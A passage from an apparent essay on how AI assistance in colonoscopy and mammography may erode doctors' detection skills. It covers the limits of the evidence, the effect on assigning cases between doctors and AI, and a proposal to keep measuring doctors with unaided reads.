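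A fall of six percentage points within months is alarming if the AI caused it. The study can't establish that it did, because it compared different patients at different times. The centres also carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Nor does the study show whether doctors had lost an ability or had got used to waiting for the AI's marks even when it was not in use, which would be easier to reverse.

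The skill in question was noticing polyps, and the AI's marks are meant to do that noticing for the doctor. While the AI is running, a doctor's weaker ability to spot polyps matters less, and her judgement about what to do with them matters more. The loss of skill shows when the software is switched off or misses something. When the British screening readers used an AI, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed than when they read without it. That difference came from relying on the AI at the time, but fading skill would add to the misses in such cases.

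Dividing cases between doctors and the AI wouldn't necessarily protect doctors' skills. A radiologist who reads only the scans that the AI classifies with low confidence gets plenty of practice at hard decisions, but a trainee who sees few normal mammograms may not learn what normal looks like. In the tumour example, if a doctor lost a fifth of her information, her unaided error would rise from 0.50 to 0.56. The AI alone would also start to outperform the two of them together at a slightly lower precision, 1.04 instead of 1.11, so automation that weakens doctors' skills can strengthen the case for automation.

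It would also undermine the calculation that assigned her the cases. The method of Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky treats the curve of human accuracy as fixed while the AI improves. A hospital that measured its radiologists in 2026 and sent them the cases where they beat the AI could still be sending them those cases in 2030, after they had lost that advantage. The remedy is to keep measuring, by having doctors read a random share of cases, including easy ones, without the AI. Those readings would take time and forgo any help the AI could have given, but they would also give the doctors practice.
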